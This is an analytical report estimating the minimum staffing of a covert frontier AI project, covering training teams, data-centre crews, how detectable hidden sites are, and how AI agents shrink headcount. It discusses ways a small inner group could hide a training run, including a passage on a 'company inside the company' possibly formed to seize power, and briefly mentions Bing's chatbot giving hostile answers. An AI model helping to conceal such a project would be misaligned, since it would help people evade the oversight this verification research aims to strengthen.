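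But the student usually ends up weaker than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models can also do well on particular tests without being as good as their teachers in general. To reason well in many different settings, a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone has to build the practice tasks and software for that, which adds back some of the labour that open weights saved.

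The four-month figure is also an average over many tests, and the gap may be wider on the hardest tasks. The gap also depends on whether other companies keep releasing open-weight models. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta has changed its plans more than once. If companies stopped releasing the best open-weight models, a group relying on them would fall further behind every month and would need the pretraining staff it had done without.

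### A minimum, role by role

The next table gives rough estimates of the number of people needed for one run. The estimates assume that the organisation already has a working cluster maintained by other people, and that AI systems do little of the work. They exclude managers, security staff and anyone who runs the finished model. The middle column is for repeating a run whose code and recipe the organisation already has. The last column is for an established laboratory trying to go beyond the best existing model.

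| Role | Repeating a run | Advancing the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design and predictions about scale | 1 | 4–8 |
| Pretraining data | 1–2 | 6–11 |
| Training software, including code for the chips | 2 | 8–11 |
| Post-training | 2–4 | 15–30 |
| Evaluation and safety testing | 1 | 5–10 |
| Watching the run | the same people | the same people |
| Total | 7–10 | 38–70 |

(These are estimates and come from no source. The range for post-training in a repeat run is Lambert's. The upper figures for design and training software follow the credits for GPT-4's image version, and those for pretraining and post-training data follow the credits for K2-Horizon. The rest is judgement.)

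The total for repeating a run is close to Paino's estimate of five to ten people, but only weakly confirms it, because the conversation was about pretraining and he may have left out post-training. If he did, his number should be compared with the four or five people in the table's first three rows.

The total for advancing the frontier is much less certain. Multiplying the repeat team by Lambert's factor of ten gives 70 to 100 people, so the table's highest total equals the bottom of his range. The three rows for pretraining design, data and software add up to 18 to 30 people, a tenth to a fifth of the number at Google. Google is in a hurry and makes models in several sizes, which explains some of the difference. Still, the low estimate of 38 is more likely to be too low than the high estimate of 70 is to be too high.

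A group that starts from open weights and applies a known method doesn't need most of the staff in the first three rows. It would need two to four people for post-training, one for evaluation and one for software, or four to six in total. They would get an improved version of the open-weight model, but it might still be some months behind the frontier.

### What goes wrong when people double up

Some roles combine well. Feinberg told The Peterman Pod that researchers have to look after training runs as well as design them, and that "you can't separate those two roles". Even the smallest repeat team has seven people, enough for a rota of five to look after the run, but the people on the rota can do little else while it lasts. If nobody prepares the post-training data in those 40 days, the project takes longer.

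The same people could also work on pretraining data first and post-training later, as some of K2-Horizon's data staff did. This might reduce a repeat team to about six people, though the work would again take longer. This approach would be less practical for a frontier team, which needs to develop its post-training methods while still deciding how to pretrain.

Having one person handle both model design and training software is riskier, although Lambert advises against separating engineers from researchers. When something looks wrong during a run, the cause may be a broken chip, a software bug or a bad design choice, or there may be no fault. The GPT-4.5 team compared interpreting these signals to "reading tea leaves". Most of its engineers guessed wrong about the PyTorch bug, but the team had plenty of people to keep looking. One person doing both jobs could spend weeks on the wrong explanation.

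Simpler methods would make such mistakes less likely. According to TeamDay, Borgeaud says even his team has a limited "budget of complexity" and will give up some performance to keep a method simple. A much smaller team would have to give up more performance. A team repeating a previous run avoids most of this loss because the code already contains the difficult choices, but a team at the frontier would have to accept a weaker model or take more risks.

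A tiny team also has no spare people. If one person handles all the pretraining data and falls ill, nobody else knows what went into the model or why. The core team would be nearly the whole staff, whereas in larger companies it is a small part. Losing the engineers who write code for the chips is a particular danger, because they are in demand at every frontier laboratory and a project that moves to a different kind of chip may need a lot of this code.

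Evaluation is the worst role to give to someone who already has another, because a bad evaluation can be harder to notice than a failed training run. For example, a person who chose the training data may not notice that it contains some of the test questions, which would make the model look more capable than it is. The GPT-4.5 team took great care to keep its test material out of the training data for this reason.

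## Staff to run the data centre and serve the model

Seven to ten people might be able to repeat a training run, but only if others keep the chips powered, cooled and connected. These workers rarely appear in a model's credits, and they can far outnumber the researchers. If the project needs a new data centre, it also needs builders, who outnumber everyone else.

### Building a site

OpenAI's best-known data centre is Stargate Abilene, in Texas. Oracle owns the chips and Crusoe develops the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site's eight buildings could supply 824 megawatts to the computers inside, at a cost of about $31 billion.

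The workforce grew quickly. Crusoe said it had over 1,000 builders on the site in January 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about 3,000 for July, and a September fact sheet from Oracle (2025) gives more than 6,400 a day. By March 2026, more than 8,000 builders had worked on the project (Oracle, 2026). Oracle's latest figure is 9,000 construction jobs, reported in Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). The last two figures are probably running totals, so they aren't comparable with the daily ones. The running total matters more for secrecy, because builders who have left can still talk about the project.

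Colossus, in Memphis, went up much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory, reportedly in 122 days. Using an existing building presumably saved a lot of work, but the short schedule doesn't show that the workforce was small. SpaceX is still expanding the Colossus sites, and has offered employees 20 per cent extra pay to go there for six weeks at a time, according to Mint's *SpaceX’s 20% pay rise for temporary relocation*.

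Much of this work needs little experience. Musk says SpaceX has divided construction into tasks that former baristas and shelf-stackers can learn in a few days, according to Journal de l'économie's *Elon Musk déclare que d'anciens baristas et employés de rayons*. He is promoting his own recruitment scheme, so the claim deserves some scepticism. If he is right, builders are easy to replace, unlike the engineers who write code for the chips. But replacing builders, or sending them home after six weeks, increases the number of people who have seen the site, which is a drawback for a secret project.

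Construction workers may never entirely leave a data centre. Fortune's *Inside today's AI data centers* (2026) reports that companies plan the largest sites in phases over decades and have to refit older ones for new AI hardware. Building a data centre and running it therefore overlap more than the job figures show.

### Running a site

Estimates of permanent jobs at Abilene vary widely. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) forecasts 400 direct jobs, with at least 50 in each building. Oracle now expects 1,000, down from nearly 1,700 in September 2025. The earlier number included a nearby 600-megawatt expansion, which Oracle and OpenAI dropped in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle's two estimates are fairly consistent, since the remaining site was to have two-thirds of the larger plan's power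 (1.2 of 1.8 gigawatts), and two-thirds of 1,700 jobs is about 1,130.

Oracle expects more than 1,600 permanent jobs at Shackelford, a site 20 kilometres from Abilene that will have 1,400 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The head of the Memphis chamber of commerce told the television station WREG that the first phase of Colossus, in Memphis, would have about 320 permanent jobs.

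| Site | Permanent jobs expected | Megawatts for computers | Jobs per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 100 | 206 | 0.5 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings (development agency) | 400 | 824 | 0.5 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings (Oracle) | 1,000 | 824 | 1.2 |
| Shackelford | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Colossus 1 | 320 | about 250 | 1.3 |

(The last column is arithmetic and comes from no source. The 250 megawatts for Colossus 1 is a rough estimate from the 230,000 chips that Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported there in January 2026. The forecast of 320 jobs is older and may refer to a smaller cluster, in which case the true ratio would be higher.)

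The agreement among these ratios is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of them share a source. The development agency supplied both the 100 jobs for the first two buildings and the 400 for all eight, and seems to have assumed 50 people per building each time. Oracle supplied the next two rows. All five figures are also forecasts by organisations that wanted local people to welcome the project.

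The one attempt to count actual employees, Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 99 people who seemed to work for xAI in Memphis. The Greater Memphis Chamber had promised up to 500 in *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*. Oligarch Watch is a critic of the company, and many technicians and guards probably have no public profile, but the gap is large enough that the forecasts may well be too high.

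Staff counts also depend on whether they include contractors. Microsoft employed only 325 people across all its Texas data centres, according to a 2024 company report cited by Advisor Perspectives. In the same report, Microsoft expected the number to reach 791 by the end of 2026, but that figure includes contractors and the sites were growing. If Abilene's 400 "direct jobs" exclude contractors and Oracle's 1,000 include them, that could explain much of the difference between the two figures. A range of 0.5 to 1.2 people per megawatt seems reasonable for a large site.

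Job advertisements show some of what these people do. In April 2025 Oracle was looking for a senior operations manager, three site leads, a physical security manager and at least 35 technicians for Abilene, according to Data Center Dynamics. The manager xAI advertised for in *Manager, Operations* would be responsible for power generation and distribution, cooling and other machinery. Few of these jobs require knowing how to train a model.

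### Why shifts set a minimum

Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and training leave each person working 44 weeks a year, the post needs about five people (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,760 hours per person).

Suppose a small data centre has one person in the control room, one electrician, one cooling technician, one technician for the chips and network, and one guard on duty at all times. Filling these five posts around the clock takes 25 people. If one technician looks after both the electrical equipment and the cooling, the total falls to 20. This choice of posts is a judgement and does not come from a source. Even the smaller crew is at least twice the size of the team that could repeat a training run.

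The minimum matters less at large sites, because they need more people anyway. The 50 people expected to work in each Abilene building could fill at most ten posts around the clock, and fewer because managers and some others work only during the day.

Some posts can stay empty at night. A broken chip can often wait until morning, since engineers regularly save the state of a training run and can restart from the last saved copy. A cooling failure is more urgent because the chips soon overheat. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. A project could save staff by leaving the cooling system unattended at night, but it would risk weeks of training and billions of dollars of hardware.

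Cleverer researchers can't do much to lower this minimum. If they cut the training time from 80 days to 40, the crew would work half as many hours in total, but it would still need nearly as many people to cover every night. The only obvious ways to reduce staffing are better equipment, automation, or having one crew look after several projects at once.

### Software engineers on call

Software also fails at night, although the engineer who fixes it can usually do so from home. Google's guide to running large services, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), recommends that engineers spend no more than a quarter of their time on call. It assumes that a main engineer and a backup are always on call, in week-long shifts, so a team in one place needs at least eight engineers. For a team split between two places, it recommends at least six in each, or 12 in total. If the two places are in different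 time zones, the engineers can avoid night shifts.

These standards are for a service that Google wants to run indefinitely without exhausting its staff. A secret project could drop the backup engineer, which would reduce the minimum from eight to four, or put up with worse conditions for a while. The engineers watching Gemini 2.0 Flash managed on little sleep for 40 days, but a model in daily use may need support for years.

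How quickly the engineers must respond also matters. The book gives five minutes as a typical limit for services the public uses and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. If the model breaks at night, a few hundred colleagues can wait half an hour for an engineer to respond, and probably until morning. Engineers with half an hour to respond can live mostly normal lives while on call, so they would tolerate being on call more often.

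The engineers who wrote the training software are the obvious people to put on call, so the project need not add anyone for this. At Google, they already look after their own runs. Sharing staff in this way is less useful after the first model is finished. If the project starts training a successor while its staff use the first model, the same few engineers have to support both.

### How large a site the project would need

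Computing power is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match a cluster's performance. xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's guide to data centres. At the usual growth rate of five times a year, a comparable run a year later would need about 500,000. The number might be lower, because a developer can train for longer on fewer chips.

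At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, we can estimate the operating staff for a separate site.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Megawatts for computers | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 20–25 |
| 100,000 | 81 | 40–100 |
| 500,000 | 404 | 200–490 |
| 1,019,000 (Abilene) | 824 | 400–1,000 |

(This is arithmetic and comes from no source. The first row uses the shift minimum, since 0.5 to 1.2 people per megawatt would give only four to ten people, too few to cover even three posts.)

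So a project with its own frontier-sized site would employ several times as many people to run the data centre as to train the model. Even the high estimate of 70 people for a team advancing the frontier is about a third of the lowest staffing estimate for a 500,000-chip site.

A smaller cluster would need fewer staff, but the run would take longer. A run that takes three months on 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 15 months on 100,000, and by then frontier models would be much better. Smaller clusters can still produce good models. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in 2024 used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and frontier training runs have grown a great deal since.

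### How visible a new site would be

Anyone near a large construction site will know that it exists. Texas Public Radio reported that average rents in Abilene rose by nearly 50 per cent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and that the local university said more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. Abilene already had a housing shortage, so the data centre isn't the only cause, but residents blame it. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) investigated worker safety at the site for Time magazine, so non-disclosure agreements evidently didn't keep that subject out of the press.

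xAI tried at first to keep the location of Colossus quiet. When the Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, its head said he couldn't identify the site "due to global security concerns", according to NPR (2024). The location was public by September. A local reporter, Neil Strebig, has since followed the project by going to hearings, requesting public records and counting gas turbines, as Hendrix (2026), in *Local Reporter Neil Strebig on Covering xAI's Expansion in Memphis and Beyond*, describes.

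Distant observers can also learn a lot about a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers combine satellite images with permits and company statements. When they could check their cooling-based estimates of a site's power against another figure, the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

Operating staff help reveal a site. In September 2025 Epoch AI's researchers took rows of neatly parked cars beside the first building at Abilene as one sign that its construction had finished. In March 2026 fewer cars by the third and fourth buildings suggested that those buildings were not yet fully in use.

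Epoch AI concludes in its guide that a data centre on this scale is much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was, so the usual comparison between them is misleading. It adds that construction involves thousands of people from many organisations, who are difficult to vet. Both arguments apply mainly to sites of about a gigawatt. A much smaller site would have fewer builders and less equipment outside.

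In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine when an international agreement on AI would become impossible to enforce because inspectors could no longer find hidden chips. They conclude that outsiders can still detect most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect because the buildings look increasingly ordinary. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container.

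Deliberate concealment makes the conclusion less reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten say 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but we can't completely rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They admit that their figure of 10,000 relies on one public study and that they have not examined concealment closely. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites than public researchers can.

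Koopmanschap and Barten also look for missing chips instead of missing buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is generous, since those chips presumably belong to many different owners.

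A site's absence from public lists is weak evidence that somebody is hiding it. By November 2026 Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 45 per cent (range 30 to 78 per cent) of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres too small or obscure to attract attention.

Size is much less of an obstacle for a project that starts from an open-weight model. Tülu 3 needed only a few hundred chips, well below the number at which a site becomes difficult to detect. A site that small might not need its own crew if it were in a building that already had guards and electricians. But a model built this way would probably lag behind the frontier, so the projects that are hardest to find from outside are also less likely to have the most capable models.

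### Using part of an existing cluster

A leading company already has clusters, so it would not need construction workers. It would need few additional operators, because technicians replace a failed chip the same way whatever it was running. No new construction would be visible from above either. Epoch AI's researchers say that even after analysing a site perfectly, they sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it each customer has.

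Renting adds to this uncertainty. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. In such arrangements, the people who maintain the machines may work for a different company from the people who train the model, and many of them could be helping without knowing it.

The project would be more visible to colleagues than to outsiders. A run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about a tenth of the Abilene data centre, and a run on 500,000 about half. Other teams want those chips for their own experiments, and customers pay to use them. Researchers whose jobs had been queued for weeks would ask why. Whoever allocates the chips would need an explanation for using half of them, even if it was only that the company was training its next model.

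In a company that trains models all the time, this would be an ordinary explanation. Using an existing cluster therefore helps most when a project is hiding its purpose or its model's capability, and less when a few employees want to hide a whole training run from their own company, because somebody tracks how expensive chips are allocated.

For a run on 500,000 H100-equivalents, a new site would need thousands of builders and about 200 to 490 operators. A project inside an existing cluster might need only four to eight on-call engineers, some or all of whom could also be on the training team.

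### Using the model only internally

An organisation that uses its model only internally needs no staff for sales, billing or customer support. Colleagues who have trouble with the model can ask the people who made it.

A project with 50 known users would have much less abuse to handle than a public service, where strangers commit fraud, harassment or worse, often through large numbers of fake accounts. But one of the 50 could still misuse the model, and a model working as an agent can do damage that nobody asked for, so somebody should read the records of what it does. In a very small project, this would probably fall to someone with several other jobs, who would be more likely to miss trouble.

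The serving software remains. Engineers have to load the model onto many chips, divide requests between them and keep answers reasonably fast. Publicly available software does much of this for open-weight models, though a new architecture may need changes to it. A company that already serves models can adapt its own. Four engineers, or eight by Google's standard, seems a plausible number to keep an internal service going, and some of them could come from the training team. (This is a judgement based on the on-call arithmetic.)

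The number of human users is a poor guide to how many chips the service needs. Ten people could each run thousands of copies of the model as agents, which might take as much computing power as serving a popular product. Even then, the project wouldn't need billing staff.

### An undisclosed model inside an existing product

Microsoft has already served a frontier model to the public without saying which one it was. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks.

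The Bing case shows that millions of people can use a model, and a company's ordinary staff can support it, before the public learns what it is. It is a limited precedent, because a covert project would have to hide more for longer. Microsoft withheld the model's name for five weeks, while openly advertising that the model was new and better.

Serving the model through an existing product requires all the jobs that internal use makes unnecessary, but the company has already filled them. Bing, for example, had people to handle complaints and sell advertising before it had a chatbot, and they could keep doing their jobs without knowing which model wrote the answers. The additional work falls mostly on the engineers who connect the new model to the product and make it fast enough.

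Users are the main risk to secrecy. Within ten days of launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because long ones had produced strange and hostile answers. Journalists published the transcripts, and people could see that something was wrong with the model without knowing its name. Users could discover a model's hidden purpose by accident in the same way, though a fault that appeared only in rare situations might go unnoticed for much longer.

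### Open release

A public release under the model's own name takes the most people. Google's most complex and important AI launches go to a group called the Smokejumpers, which Google (2026) describes as a "nimble" team of engineers and product experts. That description doesn't give the team's size, but we could infer little about a covert project from it anyway, because the Smokejumpers bring Gemini to billions of users and rely on much larger teams that run Google's products.

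An open release reveals that the model exists, so it makes sense only for a project that hides what the model is for. Such a project could leave sales, support and billing to the company's usual staff, who would believe they were working on an ordinary product. These staff would add a lot to the headcount, but few of them would need to know the model's real purpose.

A developer that publishes the model's weights needs almost no staff to serve it, because other people can run it on their own chips. But outsiders could then keep copies and test them for as long as they liked, and the developer could not withdraw the model if they found something suspicious.

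## How far AI systems can replace the staff

The estimate of 38 to 70 people for a team advancing the frontier assumes that AI systems do little of the work. By mid-2026, that was no longer true, at least at Anthropic. If AI agents can do enough of the work, a covert project could need far fewer people, but somebody would still have to direct the agents and check their output.

### A company inside the company

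The 2025 essay on secret intelligence explosions gives the fullest version of this argument. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. In the essay's scenario, a very small team of scientists with an enormous computing budget directs thousands of AI workers, which a company can confine and monitor more thoroughly than people. Few employees would therefore know about the project, whereas people who doubt that a company could keep it secret usually assume that hundreds would.

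A participant in a separate forum discussion described something similar as a company inside the company. The company's leaders would work on their most advanced system with a tiny trusted group, perhaps because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power, and everyone else would know little about it. Another participant said that information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of over a thousand people. If so, the other employees might notice little even if nobody tried to mislead them.

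Such a group could also form without any plan to hide. AI agents often cost less than an experienced engineer, so a company that keeps giving them work may end up with few people who understand its newest model. One reviewer of the essay doubted that the change could be quick, because companies have much inertia and tend to respect their employees' preferences. The argument fails if agents can do only the routine work, or if supervising them takes nearly as much labour as they save.

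### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent covers software that Anthropic uses. The company's leaders have also claimed 90 per cent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

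A newer measure rates AI's role in research and development as a whole, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work was at AL5. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, under close human direction.

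METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and reported its findings in November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thinks AI caused most of this acceleration, mainly by acting as a research assistant to people who remained in control. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

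These gains come from unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. A covert project inside a leading company could therefore start with better AI systems than any outsider can get, which is one more reason to expect the smallest projects to be inside such companies.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.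 An estimate based on Anthropic may also be wrong for its competitors.

### Why 80 per cent of the code is not 80 per cent of the labour

Writing code is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI has proposed a catalogue of research tasks that would, for example, separate writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run. Suppose that writing code took 30 per cent of a project's labour before AI. If AI then wrote 80 per cent of the code, it would take over at most 24 per cent of the labour, and less if people had to check it. (The 30 per cent is invented.)

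Much of Claude's code is also additional work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times the engineer's output in 2024. Engineers probably aren't typing more, because that fifth includes code that other programs generate and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking misses. But Claude is clearly writing 80 per cent of a much larger amount of code, so Anthropic couldn't cut 80 per cent of its engineers.

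In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so it shouldn't be counted as four years of labour saved. A small covert project with no customers could probably have tolerated the errors.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are even harder to convert into headcount. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. In METR's November report, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average. If these estimates were literally true, 38 people could do the work of 150 at the first rate, and 13 could at the second.

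There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. Anthropic itself believes the true gain in March was somewhat lower than four times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the evidence from an earlier staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

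The 12-fold figure also has to fit with models that were improving only 1.9 times as fast. If AI made one part of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, an overall gain of 1.9 times would mean that this part was originally about 52 per cent of the work. (This is arithmetic from the two figures. It treats progress on benchmarks as a measure of labour, which is crude, since each improvement may take more work than the last.)

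Anthropic's staff tripled in a year and its number of technical jobs grew too, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the company's study of its own workforce. However, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic seems to have used most of the labour it saved to do more work. A covert project could instead employ fewer people, but would give up some of the extra speed.

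### Which jobs AI can take over

Writing software that makes training run efficiently looks like one of the easier jobs to automate. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that real training runs wouldn't speed up this much, because the result depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Still, its workforce study found that AI had a particularly clear effect on jobs for performance engineers, who do this kind of work. If this continues, a covert project would depend less on the engineers who write code for the chips.

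Claude can also help fix faults. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. A small team could let an agent handle such faults at night and wake somebody only when it got stuck, so the team would have less need for the five-person rota for a training run.

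Agents have done well at research when people set the question. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which two people and a group of Claude-powered agents each worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. The people closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation for a project trying to advance the frontier.

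Judgement is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session in the wrong direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are good at catching mistakes, but a project that let them overrule its best researchers might well make worse decisions.

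AI agents can't replace a failed chip or guard a door. A separate site for 500,000 chips would still need most of its 200 to 490 operators, however few researchers the project had. Automation therefore makes the biggest difference to projects that use an existing data centre.

### The cost of supervision

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another finding from Anthropic's workforce study, that in August 2026 the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. The study also found that "meta-work", which means setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10 per cent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These percentages are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how much of people's working time went on supervision.

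Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people causes 80 per cent of the delays. The first version seems more likely, since Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also takes the study to mean that agents wait longer than they work.

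Hochstein, who blogs about software and complex systems, adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight probably costs very little, but an engineer who stays up to answer it may make worse decisions the next day. A small project might reasonably leave most of its agents idle most of the time.

He connects the study to an old idea from safety research, that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. If that is right, we would underestimate the staff needed if we just listed the jobs and crossed off those AI can do. Some of the new work is reviewing code, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude can do some of the reviewing too, but Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's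 website.

Relying on agents also makes it easy to lose track of what a project is doing. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". An employee of a large company could probably find a colleague who understood the code, but a group of five might not include anyone who did.

A tiny group would avoid some meetings. The median Anthropic employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company's rapid growth may partly explain the increase.

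### How many people would remain

We can estimate the remaining staff with a simple model:

staff needed = *S* × (1 − *a* + *v*),

where *S* is the number of people before automation, *a* is the share of their labour that AI takes over, and *v* is the labour spent supervising AI, as a share of the original total. Suppose that a project had 150 people, AI took over 80 per cent of their labour, and supervision took 10 per cent of the original total. It would need 150 × (0.2 + 0.1), or 45 people. Of these, 30 would do the work that AI couldn't do and 15 would supervise.

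In this example, supervision takes an eighth as much labour as AI saves. The next table applies this ratio and a more pessimistic one, a quarter, to other levels of automation.

| Share of labour that AI takes over | Staff left out of 150, supervision at one-eighth | Staff left out of 150, supervision at one-quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 116 | 121 |
| 58% | 74 | 85 |
| 80% | 45 | 60 |
| 95% | 25 | 43 |

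(This is arithmetic and comes from no source. The first row counts only the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic. The second adds half of the work on which it "collaborates", which is a guess.)

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 suggest that the second row describes the present more plausibly than the third. AI would then have cut the staff needed by about half, which is still some way short of 70 per cent. A 70 per cent cut may come soon, given how quickly the share of work that Claude leads rose between February and August.

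As automation increases, supervision takes up a larger share of the remaining staff. In the last row, it accounts for about 18 of the 25 people in the middle column and 36 of the 43 in the right-hand column. Even if AI did all the original work, 19 or 38 supervisors, respectively, would remain in the staffing model. At that point, more capable agents would do little to reduce the headcount unless they also needed less checking.

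The model is less reliable for the minimum team of 38 to 70 people. Applying the second row's percentage reduction, with supervision at one-eighth, would leave 19 to 34 people, and applying the third row's would leave 11 to 21. These figures are probably too low, because the difficult judgement that AI does worst presumably makes up a larger share of the work in such a small team.

### Whether chips set the limit

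Adding AI workers may not help much if they all have to wait for chips to run experiments on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports mixed evidence on this. Around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But checking that a method still works at a larger scale takes much more computing power. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

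METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic. This is some evidence that chips are not yet the main constraint there, though Anthropic has far more chips than most developers.

A shortage of chips would limit how much AI could speed up a project, but it wouldn't necessarily increase the number of people needed. If every team has to wait three weeks for an experiment to finish, a small team is at less of a disadvantage. AI agents also use chips, so an inner group that relied on them would have more computing power to explain. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

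This could also show up in a company's accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. A sudden rise might mean that agents were replacing people. On its own it would be weak evidence of a covert project, because a company openly automating its research would show the same rise.

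### How AI workers could expose a project

AI workers remove some of the usual signs of a secret project, because nobody has to recruit them and they don't leave for a competitor. Scher considers AI systems much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. The agents for a frontier project would probably need a data centre, which would reduce this advantage.

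Colleagues may also hear less about each other's work. An Anthropic employee recalled that people used to ask one another for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, but now ask Claude. The employee said each favour had created "a little mutual awareness". Losing this matters only modestly in an ordinary company, but it would give people outside a covert group fewer chances to find out what the group was doing.

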